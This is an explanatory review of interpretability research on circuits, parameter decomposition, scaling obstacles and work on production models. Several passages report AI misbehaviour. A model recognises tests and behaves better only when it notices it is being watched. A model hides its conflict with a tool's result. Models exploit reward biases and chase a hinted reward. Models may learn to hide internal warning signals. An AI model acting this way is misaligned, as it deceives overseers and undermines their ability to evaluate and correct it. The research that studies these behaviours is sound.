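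These results show that the dense model has directions that influence the same choices, but not that it computes them with the same circuit. A sparse model could imitate a dense one through different steps, just as a transcoder can imitate an MLP. The researchers call the results preliminary and suggest that bridging a sparse model to a larger one on a single narrow subject, such as refusal or deception, would take less work than explaining everything.

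### Splitting the weights of an ordinary model

Parameter decomposition looks for simplicity in a dense model without training a sparse one. It splits each weight matrix into a sum of very simple matrices:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term responds to one direction in its input, v, and writes to one direction in its output, u. A matrix can be split into such terms in endless ways, so the method looks for a split in which only a few terms matter on any given input.

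The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, keeps only the few parts it estimates matter most. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that it largely recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks, but it needed a lot of tuning and still mixed some mechanisms together. Stochastic parameter decomposition instead trains a second network to predict which parts matter, and checks the predictions by weakening the other parts at random.

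*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) replaces some of this random weakening with an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination. Suppose one term adds 2 to a logit difference and another subtracts 2. Removing both leaves the difference unchanged, so a test that removes everything outside a circuit at once would wrongly treat both as irrelevant. An adversary would remove only one, which changes the difference by 2 and shows that the terms matter.

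The researchers applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out only the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and vectors to logits. About 10,000 terms were in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each token position. The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost", and they looked for the terms responsible with and without the adversary.

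| Terms kept | Probability of "her" with all other terms removed | Probability when an adversary weakens the other terms |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (found without the adversary) | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 (found with the adversary) | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six terms give an appealing but very incomplete account of the computation. Some carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and others respond to the verb and promote a pronoun. Running only these terms gives the right answer even when "lady" replaces "princess", but the full model also has to suppress other continuations. Bushnaq and colleagues think a large share of earlier circuit research has the same problem.

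Closing the angle bracket in "< u , v" took 158 terms with the adversary and 14 without it. The sparse Python model needed only 12 nodes to close a string, but the comparison is rough because the units, tasks and tests differ.

The researchers say that even the large graphs are incomplete explanations. Like Anthropic's attribution graphs, they record how strongly one part influenced another on a prompt, but nobody can calculate the model's output from them. The decomposition also loses some of the model's ability, since with only the important terms it predicts text about as well as the original model did after 8% to 12% of its training. An adversary given 160 steps instead of 20 to find a damaging combination still wrecks the output. The researchers don't think perfect resistance is the right goal, because an adversary can also exploit meaningless noise, but they don't know how much resistance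 is enough.

They also edited the model by changing one term, which was active at the start of emoticons such as ":)". Changing the direction this term writes to made the model complete emoticons as surprised faces. The researchers had picked a favourable case, and conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same behaviour with fewer side effects. Still, few circuit studies end with a deliberate change to a model's weights that works as intended.

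In the post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team calls the approach more or less ready for models that people care about. The first results on larger models are mixed. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tried it on one matrix of Gemma-2-2B. They showed a language model four texts on which a term was active and one text from another term, and asked it to find the odd one out. The language model was right 20% of the time, no better than guessing. It was right 62% of the time on terms from their own method, which trains the terms to reproduce the matrix's immediate output and ties each one to a feature in the activations. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival method and covers only one matrix.

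Cao and colleagues also decomposed one matrix of Qwen3-8B and applied their method to the IOI heads in GPT-2 small. In those heads, they found separate terms for detecting a repeated name and for induction, both of which feed an S-inhibition head. These steps were already known, but the method locates them more precisely in the weights.

### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Dense models may also be less tangled than researchers assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits of individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, without training any replacement for those neurons. The task was subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents".

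Earlier comparisons mostly used the MLP's output, which mixes the contributions of all the neurons. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The researchers think this is because each neuron applies its non-linear function separately, which makes the model's features more likely to line up with neurons. With a better method of estimating each neuron's influence, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. Features from sparse autoencoders did not give smaller circuits.

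A dense model with eight billion parameters can have a fairly small circuit for a simple task. But that circuit has 200 neurons, compared with two in the sparse model's string circuit, and identifying them does not explain what each one computes. The method also takes the attention patterns as given when it estimates influence, as in Anthropic's graphs.

Arora and colleagues also repeated Anthropic's study of how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They found small groups of neurons that map a city to its state, and changing their activity changed the answer. These neurons are part of the model itself, so the result doesn't depend on a transcoder, which could introduce an intermediate step that the model doesn't use. The result supports the explanation that Llama first identifies the state and then its capital, though Claude 3.5 Haiku, the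 model Anthropic studied, doesn't necessarily do the same.

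## Obstacles that grow with model size

If model size prevents researchers from finding complete mechanisms, the same task should be harder to explain in larger models. Arora and colleagues' circuit of 200 neurons in an eight-billion-parameter model is some evidence against this, but it covers only one simple task. Other researchers have directly compared models of different sizes, or tried to establish what makes circuits hard to find in general.

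### The same tasks in larger models

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia's developers published 154 snapshots of each model, taken over 300 billion tokens of training text. The researchers searched these snapshots for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on each of four tasks: IOI, greater-than, subject-verb agreement, and choosing between "he" and "she".

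Above a certain size, larger models didn't learn these tasks any sooner. Name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, regardless of model size. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) similarly reports that heads that attend to the previous token emerged at about the same point in every training run of the tiny Pythia-14M.

Individual heads changed function during training. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion, when other heads took on that role. The IOI algorithm persisted through these changes. For each of its three steps, Tigges and colleagues divided the effect of removing the named heads by the effect of removing everything that could influence the next step. This ratio was generally above 50% in all models with at least 160 million parameters, and above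 70% for the last step.

So the outline of the IOI account carries over to a model about 18 times larger, with small differences. For example, Pythia-160M's circuit lacks the duplicate-token heads found in the larger models' circuits. But a score of 50% means that components outside the account matter as much as those in it, and the account seems to be about as incomplete in the larger models as it was in the small one.

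Larger models had larger circuits, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.9 between model size and the number of components in the circuit, depending on the task. This agrees with Gao and Gao's finding that larger Qwen3 models spread the reading of labels over more heads. However, these are counts of components, and a larger model has more components to include, so its circuit may not be a larger share of the model. Tigges and colleagues also warn that they studied one model family on tasks simple enough for small models, and that harder tasks may behave differently.

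### Benchmark scores by model and task

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for methods that find circuits. Each method ranks a model's connections by importance, and the benchmark tests circuits that contain between 0.1% and 100% of them. The main score is the average gap, across these sizes, between a circuit's faithfulness and a perfect match, so lower is better. Random circuits score about 0.75, which is what a method would score if its circuits recovered nothing with up to half of the connections and then improved steadily to a perfect match. The table shows the best score any method achieved.

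| Task | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | – | – | – | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice (object colours) | – | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| School science, easy | – | – | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| School science, hard | – | – | – | 0.18 |

The largest model does as well as the smallest on IOI. Scores on the multiple-choice tasks get somewhat worse with size, but the models come from different families, and the colour task has only 50 questions in each test set. The clearest pattern is in the last column, where one model's score ranges from 0.00 to 0.18 depending on the task. The gaps in the table show why size is hard to separate from difficulty. GPT-2 small answers only 3% of the science questions correctly, so it has no mechanism for them to compare with Llama's.

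*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports later submissions from three teams, which improved only two of the eleven scores, by 0.01 each. Gains were larger on a second score, which rewards circuits for favouring the right answer as strongly as possible. The best entry for IOI in GPT-2 small raised that score from 2.30 to 2.43, but a circuit that matched the model would score 1, so these circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does. Several entries covered only the two smallest models, possibly because of memory or time limits.

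A circuit can also be large even when the score is low. A method that fails completely at every circuit size up to 1% of the model's connections adds only about 0.01 to its main score. That 1% is 325 connections in GPT-2 small, but about 16,000 of the roughly 1.6 million in Llama-3.1-8B, counted the same way. Even if the methods find the right 1% equally well in both models, a person has about 49 times as many connections to explain in Llama-3.1-8B.

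The benchmark's second part tests whether a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. The sum 17 + 25 needs a carry and 30 + 47 doesn't. If the model works this way, copying the part of the activation that represents the carry from the second sum into the first should change its answer from 42 to 32. The best method produced the predicted answer 65% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B and 44% in Gemma-2 2B, and later submissions did not improve on this. By the benchmark's measure, researchers can almost perfectly identify the connections Llama uses for arithmetic, but the obvious guess about the algorithm often fails.

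### The cost of searching

The computation required for exact activation patching increases with model size, partly because the method needs a separate run of the model for every connection. Llama-3.1-8B has about 49 times as many connections as GPT-2 small, and each run takes roughly 65 times as much computation, so testing every connection takes about 3,000 times as much. Mueller and colleagues call exact patching intractable as models grow.

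Attribution patching avoids most of this computation by using gradients to estimate every connection's effect in a fixed number of runs. The simple version is often inaccurate, but refined versions got many of the best scores in the table. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, one scored 0.01 (lower is better) while exact patching scored 0.49, perhaps because exact patching was so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples.

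Searching for whole routes through the model takes much more computation. At each layer of GPT-2 small, a route can go through one of 12 heads or skip them, then go through the MLP or skip it. That gives 26 options per layer and about 10¹⁷ routes through 12 layers. Doubling the number of layers squares this figure. In *IPE*, Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) score whole routes and extend only the promising ones. On IOI, their method scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, which has more layers. They suspect the search found too few connections in the deeper model.

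Features make the problem worse, since a model can have millions of them. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) avoid interventions by recording a model's activations on many texts and using regression to predict later features from earlier ones, keeping only the strongest links. On benchmark models, this was about as accurate as methods based on intervention and took a fraction of the computation. They applied it to models with up to nine billion parameters. They describe the result as a map of which components depend on which, and don't claim to recover the exact effect of each link. Methods that need less computation make it possible to search a large model, but their results then need checking with interventions.

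### Hard in the worst case

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), by Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham, proves that many questions about finding circuits in multilayer perceptrons (networks without attention) are computationally intractable. A typical question is whether a network contains a circuit below a given size that reproduces its behaviour. The paper also proves that accepting an approximate answer often doesn't help. Some more modest questions are tractable.

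A question about networks is intractable if, on the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, no method can answer it quickly for every possible network. The proofs do not show that the networks people train are among the hard cases. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that training a network with just three neurons is intractable in the same worst-case sense, yet developers now train networks with billions of parameters. Circuit searches could also turn out to be practical despite being intractable in the worst case. But nobody has a quick way to check that a circuit is complete, whereas a developer can easily check whether a trained network predicts text well.

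Exhaustive search is infeasible even in the smallest language models. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, and Qwen3-4B's 1,152 heads have about 10³⁴⁷. The increase makes no practical difference because GPT-2 small already has too many subsets to search. The feasibility of exhaustive search therefore distinguishes toy networks from language models much more than it distinguishes small language models from large ones.

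### Models of the same size that work differently

A full explanation of one model might not apply to another. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared three models that use about one billion parameters per token: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that has seven billion parameters but activates only some of them for each token. Xu selected attention heads by where they attend, replaced their outputs with averages, and measured the change in IOI accuracy in percentage points.

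| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Name mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different group matters most in each model. Xu repeated the comparison on greater-than, sequences such as days of the week, and a task that matches people to cities. No two of the twelve combinations of task and model shared both the same most important group and a similar effect. Xu concludes that researchers should look for the circuit separately in each model.

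The models may be more alike than the table suggests. Removing the S-inhibition heads from OLMoE left its accuracy unchanged but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, so these heads do matter there. In Pythia, removing the name movers alone slightly helped. When Xu removed them together with the S-inhibition heads, the logit difference fell from 4.00 to −0.47, which suggests that other heads had compensated for the missing name movers. That would also help reconcile this result with Tigges and colleagues' finding that name movers operate throughout the Pythia family.

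Xu's results also call for caution because GPT-2 small preferred the right name on only 57% of prompts, compared with 99.3% in the original study, so the two setups must differ in some important way. Each of the three models also comes from a single training run. A study by He and colleagues found different sets of important heads in copies of GPT-2 small that differed only in their random starting points, so such variation may not require a different architecture.

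All of this means production models take more work to study, because researchers can't simply reuse an explanation from an open model. But the variation exists between models of the same size, so it isn't an effect of scale.

### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout during training caused the backup behaviour in GPT-2 small. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues) found the same behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it.

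The researchers measured each layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts both by its direct contribution to the top answer's logit and by how far that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. The replacement should lower the logit by at least the layer's direct contribution, since it might also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less.

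The following example, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. The figures are contributions to the right answer's logit.

| | Intact model | First layer removed |
|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | 3 | 0 |
| Later attention layer | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Late MLPs | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| Total | 2 | 1.1 |

The first layer contributes 3 to the total, but removing it lowers the total by only 0.9. The later attention layer makes up 1 of the missing 3, and the MLPs make up 1.1 by pushing the answer down less than before. Removing another layer that contributes 1, with nothing to compensate for it, would lower the total by 1. Ranking the two layers by ablation would therefore put the one that contributes 1 above the one that contributes 3.

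Chinchilla showed both kinds of compensation. One later attention layer usually increased its contribution while the others hardly changed. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's score, lowered it less. Together, the two effects offset about 70% of the loss in the middle layers.

This repair is a serious problem for automated searches that remove parts one at a time, but researchers can work around it. Repair was quite regular, and at layer 23 of 32 the size of the layer's contribution predicted 92% of the variation in the size of the repair. Researchers can also hold later components fixed while they remove a part, as path patching does. Holding them fixed works best near the output, because early layers contribute almost nothing directly and act through later layers.

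There is little evidence that self-repair gets worse with size. It was already strong in GPT-2 small, where removing the name movers barely lowered the logit difference. The studies of larger models used different tasks or removed different parts, so the figures can't show a trend in either direction.

### AND, OR and adder gates

Components can also be redundant without any of them changing its behaviour. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) classifies the ways two components can combine to activate a third.

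| Gate | C is active if | Corrupt A in a clean run | Restore A in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | A and B are both intact | C fails | No change |
| OR | A or B is intact | No change | C recovers |
| Adder | Each input adds its share | C weakens | C partly recovers |

Heimersheim and Nanda described the cases in the first two rows. Most automatic searches only corrupt components, so they tend to miss part of an OR gate. A search that removes connections one at a time will discard A, because B still works, and then keep B, because nothing else is left.

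Chen and colleagues run one search that corrupts components and another that restores them. They assign connections found only by corruption to AND gates, those found only by restoration to OR gates, and those found by both to adders. They tested this on GPT-2 small. In the IOI task, the inputs to an OR gate almost always came from heads with the same role, such as two name movers, while AND gates usually combined heads with different roles. Removing a circuit found by combining both searches damaged the model more than removing one of the same size found by corruption alone, so the combined circuit contained more of what the model uses.

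Combining the searches also made the results more repeatable. One method searched for IOI circuits of 5,000 connections from different random starting points. When it searched in both directions, the circuits differed from one another by about 510 fewer connections on average, and their faithfulness was about the same.

The method's classification depends on where each search draws the line between important and unimportant connections. The analysis also assumes that each gate acts directly on the output. Suppose instead that an answer needs either A and B together or D and E together. Corrupting A alone doesn't change the answer because D and E still work, and restoring A alone doesn't change it because B is still corrupted. The same is true of B, D and E, so corrupting or restoring one part at a time misses all four.

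Deeper models have more layers in which gates could feed into other gates, so this problem could well get worse with size. Chen and colleagues ran all their language model experiments on GPT-2 small, so they did not test whether it does, but they found that one-sided patching gives incomplete circuits even in that model.

### More than one explanation can fit

The last obstacle is that a behaviour may not have a single correct explanation. For example, a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 could check that at least one input is 1 and then rule out the case where both are. It could instead check for "only the first" and "only the second" and output 1 if either is true. The two algorithms agree on all four possible inputs, so it is impossible to tell from the outputs alone which one the network uses.

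Interventions on the intermediate steps don't always help to decide between explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks that compute logical functions like this one and are small enough for every candidate explanation to be listed. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and several algorithms could pass the same causal tests. Different analyses can also give different circuits for one behaviour, which *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) considers perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery.

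More flexible tools make it easier to find an explanation that fits but isn't true of the model. In the benchmark's second part, some of the best results came from a method that transforms activations non-linearly before looking for a variable such as the position of the correct option. Arad and colleagues warn that such methods may be able to find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't use.

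Rival explanations can fit the same behavior even in networks with a handful of neurons, so their existence doesn't explain why large models are harder to understand than small ones. Researchers still explained convincingly how a small network does modular addition, because their formula for the logits ruled out most rival explanations. Larger models may well allow more rivals, but we can't compare the numbers because it is impossible to list all the candidates even in GPT-2 small.

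## What researchers now attempt on production models

Few teams seem to have looked for a complete mechanism in a production model, so the lack of a published one is not good evidence that such mechanisms are out of reach. The most sustained published attempt is the line-breaking study of October 2025, and Anthropic's interpretability team has mostly worked on other questions since then. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated feed of the team's publications, lists six pieces between that study and July 2026, not counting short updates. Judging by their summaries, five concern what a model's activations represent or what the model can report about them, and the sixth presents a tool for studying attention heads.

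### Reading activations in newer Claude models

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations that represent emotions. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. The researchers averaged its activations over the stories for each emotion, then subtracted the average across all emotions. Activity along the resulting vectors depends on a text's meaning, not just on its emotional words. When a user mentions taking Tylenol, for example, this activity depends on whether the dose is safe or dangerous.

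To find out whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and converted its choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. These experiments identify a representation and show that it influences the output, but they don't show which heads and MLPs compute it from the user's message or how later layers turn it into a choice. *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, a paper at the ICML machine learning conference, is motivated by the same gap and looks for the components that produce emotional signals.

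*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces a more general way to read activations, called the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, the researchers measure how a small change in the residual stream hℓ affects the final layer's residual stream at the same and later positions, and average the result over 1,000 prompts:

Jℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂hℓ

The lens multiplies an activation by Jℓ and converts the result to vocabulary scores to find the words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. While Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

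The lens identifies concepts, but it replaces all the later layers with a single matrix, so it can't show what those layers do. It also covers only part of the model's activity. According to Anthropic's *global workspace* announcement, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts when researchers blocked the representations that the lens finds. Even a full account of those representations would therefore leave out much of factual recall.

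In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe activations in sentences. One copy of the model describes an activation, and a second, shortened copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, and the rebuilt activations capture 60% to 80% of the variance in the originals. The descriptions often contain false details, such as a historical source that the input text never mentions, but their broad themes are more reliable.

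Descriptions of what a model represents internally can be useful without revealing a mechanism. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions showed that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker before there was any plausible clue to this. This led the researchers to the source of the behaviour, faulty training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with an answer in the original language. It didn't show them how the model computes the behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't currently show the algorithms a model implements.

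The researchers came closer to finding a circuit on one prompt, where they also used an attribution graph. Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool to solve a problem whose answer is 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. In the graph, "ends in 91" features were already active while the model read the question, and the model later attended more strongly to this early result than to the tool's output.

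This outlines an algorithm in which the model works out the answer in advance, then gives it priority over the tool's. It falls well short of the working standard for a complete mechanism because it covers only one prompt and doesn't explain how the model calculated 491 or why its attention favoured that answer.

### Four attention heads in Haiku

Luger and colleagues tried to describe individual attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their tool, HeadVis, shows where a head attends across a large collection of ordinary text and which features cause it to attend there.

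One head was easy to explain. It attends from the word "gleam" in a poem to the line break after "dream", because it matches the "ee" sounds, and then promotes another line break. A second head was already known from the line-breaking study to help measure line width. HeadVis showed that it also connects the pieces of long words, and the two tokens of years such as 1776. The connection between year tokens is strong only for years up to 1986, a limit that was not apparent from the head's attention patterns or features.

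A third head picks out places that don't belong. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country, although one of the five is foreign. From the country's name, the head attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others 98% of the time. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have somewhat similar vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. The head's weights transform these vectors so that the similarity becomes −0.47 for the country's own cities and close to zero for foreign ones, which is why the foreign city gets more attention. But many of the ordinary texts that activate this head don't fit the pattern.

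The last head selects the correct option in multiple-choice questions. It seems to have the broader function of attending to whatever content the model has marked as relevant. Luger and colleagues say they are "nowhere near a complete description" of it.

Lack of effort only partly explains why complete mechanisms are missing. These researchers had full access to the weights and a tool built for the purpose, yet they could explain most of the heads only on selected inputs. To describe the complete mechanism for one behaviour, researchers need to know what its heads compute on the relevant inputs, though not everything those heads do elsewhere.

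Luger and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to attention having no equivalent of transcoders. An MLP neuron is simple to describe because it writes to one direction. An attention head can write to many directions, so it can do several unrelated jobs. The researchers suspect that some jobs are also spread over several heads, but they have no confirmed example of this from a real language model.

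### Google DeepMind's change of aim

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team describes its disappointment with the progress of such work, including its own, and gives five reasons why the goal still seems far off:

- Models store features in superposition, sometimes across several layers.
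- Newer models rely more on sampled text, long interactions and tools, which makes their algorithms much more complex.
- Sparse autoencoders and similar methods leave a significant error that shows no sign of going away.
- Self-repair makes the results of interventions hard to interpret.
- Inherently interpretable models show no sign of becoming cheap enough for frontier use.

Team leader Neel Nanda and his colleagues had already counted their failure to explain the athlete lookup in 2023 as evidence against full reverse engineering. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, summarised the newer view as a hope that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would help, alongside other safety methods.

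The team also argues that partial understanding is often enough. Before releasing Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers took the difference in activations between two prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) says that the pursuit of near-complete understanding had been useless for this.

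This is a good argument about priorities, but it isn't evidence that complete mechanisms are impossible. The team can't rule out that the ambitious approach would work with more time and investment, and doesn't want everyone to abandon it. The team also acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether an intervention meant to remove a model's awareness of being tested has done so or merely had side effects. Knowing the mechanism would help researchers tell the difference.

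The team now chooses a concrete test problem, tries simple methods first, and aims to limit open-ended exploration to two weeks before looking for a way to validate the findings. Nanda gives the example of reading Gemini 3's training transcripts to find strange behaviour, a task that doesn't involve circuits. The athlete project took far longer and might have been dropped under the two-week limit. So if the team publishes no complete mechanisms in the next few years, that will be weak evidence about whether anyone could find them.

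### Leo Gao's case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse Python models, argued for the ambitious goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post Gao describes as a personal opinion. Gao compares partial methods to debugging software by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger. The difference would matter most when a model's behaviour fits several explanations, for example if it might be scheming. Gao also thinks that people who know why a safety method works can better predict whether it will work on future models.

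As evidence of progress, Gao points out that the sparse models' circuits are far simpler than the IOI circuit and have passed a somewhat stricter test. Gao acknowledges that the circuits come from models trained to be interpretable, but guesses that the techniques could be extended to existing models. None of this progress applies to a production model yet. Gao proposes a nearer goal of building an interpretable model on the level of GPT-1.

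Gao writes that the strictest measures give "a score of precisely zero" for every existing method, so researchers have to use weaker ones. This discourages stricter testing, because a researcher who adopts it may do better work and still get a result that looks no more impressive than those in earlier papers. Gao proposes that the field value rigour more highly.

Gao doesn't specify which measures give zero, and a measure can't show which method is closest to succeeding if they all score zero. But the slow uptake of causal scrubbing suggests that the incentive problem is real.

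One commenter on the post challenges the goal itself, arguing that nobody can hold all the detail of a large model in their head. In their view, answering one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because a fully reliable answer has to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the model that would overturn it. That leaves good informal arguments instead of proofs. The commenter used to be more hopeful about these, but now thinks self-repair and negative heads make such arguments hard to construct in practice too.

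This objection is strong against claims about a whole model, such as that it contains no deceptive plan, but weaker against an account of one behaviour. Researchers found negative heads and backup heads in the IOI circuit, and self-repair in Chinchilla was fairly predictable. These effects make a complete account longer and harder to check, but they don't obviously make it impossible. The commenter also supports most of the research that Gao recommends, and mainly objects to directing it towards a goal that is probably unattainable.

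Another commenter defends the ambitious approach by arguing that there is a limit to what pragmatic methods can achieve. If developers use an internal warning signal to correct a model, they give it an incentive to hide the signal. This commenter would call an approach promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour.

### Access, cost and labour

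Few people can look for a complete mechanism in Claude, because its weights aren't public. The public version of HeadVis covers every head in Gemma 3 1B, an open Google model, but only a subset of Haiku's heads. It also doesn't let people enter their own sentences, as Luger and colleagues did to work out that one head looks for the foreign city.

Outsiders can't always reproduce the behaviour either. In one experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Opus 4.6 gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one, because its instructions indicated a reward for even numbers. The result did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

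Tools for open models are improving. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, has featured Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in its updates. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced public circuit tracing that includes attention. Closed weights limit how many people can work on production models and check the results, but they can't be the main obstacle. Anthropic has full access to Claude, and anyone can download Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-4B, yet the best accounts of all these models still have large gaps.

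The computing power required varies with the method. For Gemma-3-27B, the main stage of training a natural language autoencoder took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 580 chip-hours. Many organisations could afford this, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the cost may be prohibitive for frontier models. Running the system also takes a lot of computing power because it generates about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing one layer's activations for a 10,000-token transcript therefore takes about five million tokens.

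Researchers' labour may be a tighter limit. In its *natural language autoencoders* announcement, Anthropic says trained researchers still have to carefully interpret the output of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs. In *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) note that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations. They tried averaging the model's activations over a whole message before extracting features, which reduces the number a thousandfold for a message of 1,000 tokens.

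For Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a judge model preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a message 77% of the time. But averaging discards the token-by-token detail a researcher would need to trace a circuit.

### How much agents can do

AI agents have taken over some of this work. Google DeepMind's team lists, among the field's successes, investigations systematic enough for agents to carry out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to investigate the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit the biases of reward models. Some agents using a natural language autoencoder identified the root cause of the model's behavior without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But the agents only had to discover that the model had learned about these biases and was exploiting them, not trace how it did so.

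Tracing a computation requires knowing what each feature does, and the results on this are weaker. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two features that are both active on the word "green" when a user asks for the colour of grass. Suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other has no effect, apparently because it mainly helps the model write the numerical colour codes that programmers use.

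The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar-looking features and asked it to rank them by how likely each was to change the answer. In the table, a score of 0 means Opus always ranked the right feature first, and guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average rank of the right feature |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Texts, and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
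| Texts, and the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the usual descriptions, Opus did little better than guessing. With all the information, it ranked the right feature between second and third out of five on average. Goel and colleagues present this result as preliminary, and the test covered only ten groups. Stronger models may also do better. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from the University of Oxford, proposes experiments and baselines for automating interpretability but doesn't yet report results.

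More capable agents would still need a reliable way to tell whether they had succeeded. An agent that only had to maximise faithfulness could easily find a circuit that does the task differently from the model, as Drori's searches did in sparse models. Stricter measures of the kind Gao wants would help researchers compare papers, and agents could also use them to check their own explanations.
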